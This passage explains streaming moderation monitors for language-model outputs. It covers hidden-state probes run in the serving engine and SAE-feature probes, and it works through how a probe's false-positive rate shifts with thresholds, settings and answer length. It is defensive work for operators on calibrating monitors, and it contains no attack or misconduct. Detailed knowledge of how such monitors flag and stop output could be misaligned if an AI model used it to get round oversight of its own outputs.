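A probe inside the serving engine can also score each token as it is generated and stop an unsafe answer before the user has seen most of it. *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs* (Li and Xue, 2026) describes such a monitor, built in vLLM for an 8-billion-parameter model. The probe took less than a millisecond per token, while a separate guard model took about 480 milliseconds per response. The probe was less accurate than the guard models against human labels.

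This monitor's FPR depends on T and on other settings the operator chooses: how to combine token scores, how many times they must cross T, whether a higher threshold applies at the start of the answer, and how often the probe runs. A threshold record for such a monitor has to include all of these.

The FPR also depends on answer length because, as with the agent tasks earlier, more checks mean more false alarms. Suppose each token of a harmless answer has an independent 0.01% chance of reaching T, and one crossing stops the answer. The monitor then stops 2.0% of harmless answers that are 200 tokens long. If a new release writes 400 tokens on average, it stops 3.9%, although the scores haven't changed. Running the probe on every fourth token of a 200-token answer would reduce the rate to 0.5%. In practice, scores of neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the differences would be smaller, but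 the operator should still measure the FPR on answers from the new build.

Some monitors have no single threshold T to reset. *GateWatch* (2026) runs probes in the serving engine, each combining yes-or-no features from a sparse autoencoder. For example, a spam probe can check whether a feature for commercial offers has fired on any token so far and whether one for personal forms of address fired on the latest token. Each feature has its own threshold, and an update could move any of them. The operator can still count flags on harmless prompts, but after a failure they have to find out which features changed before deciding what to repair.
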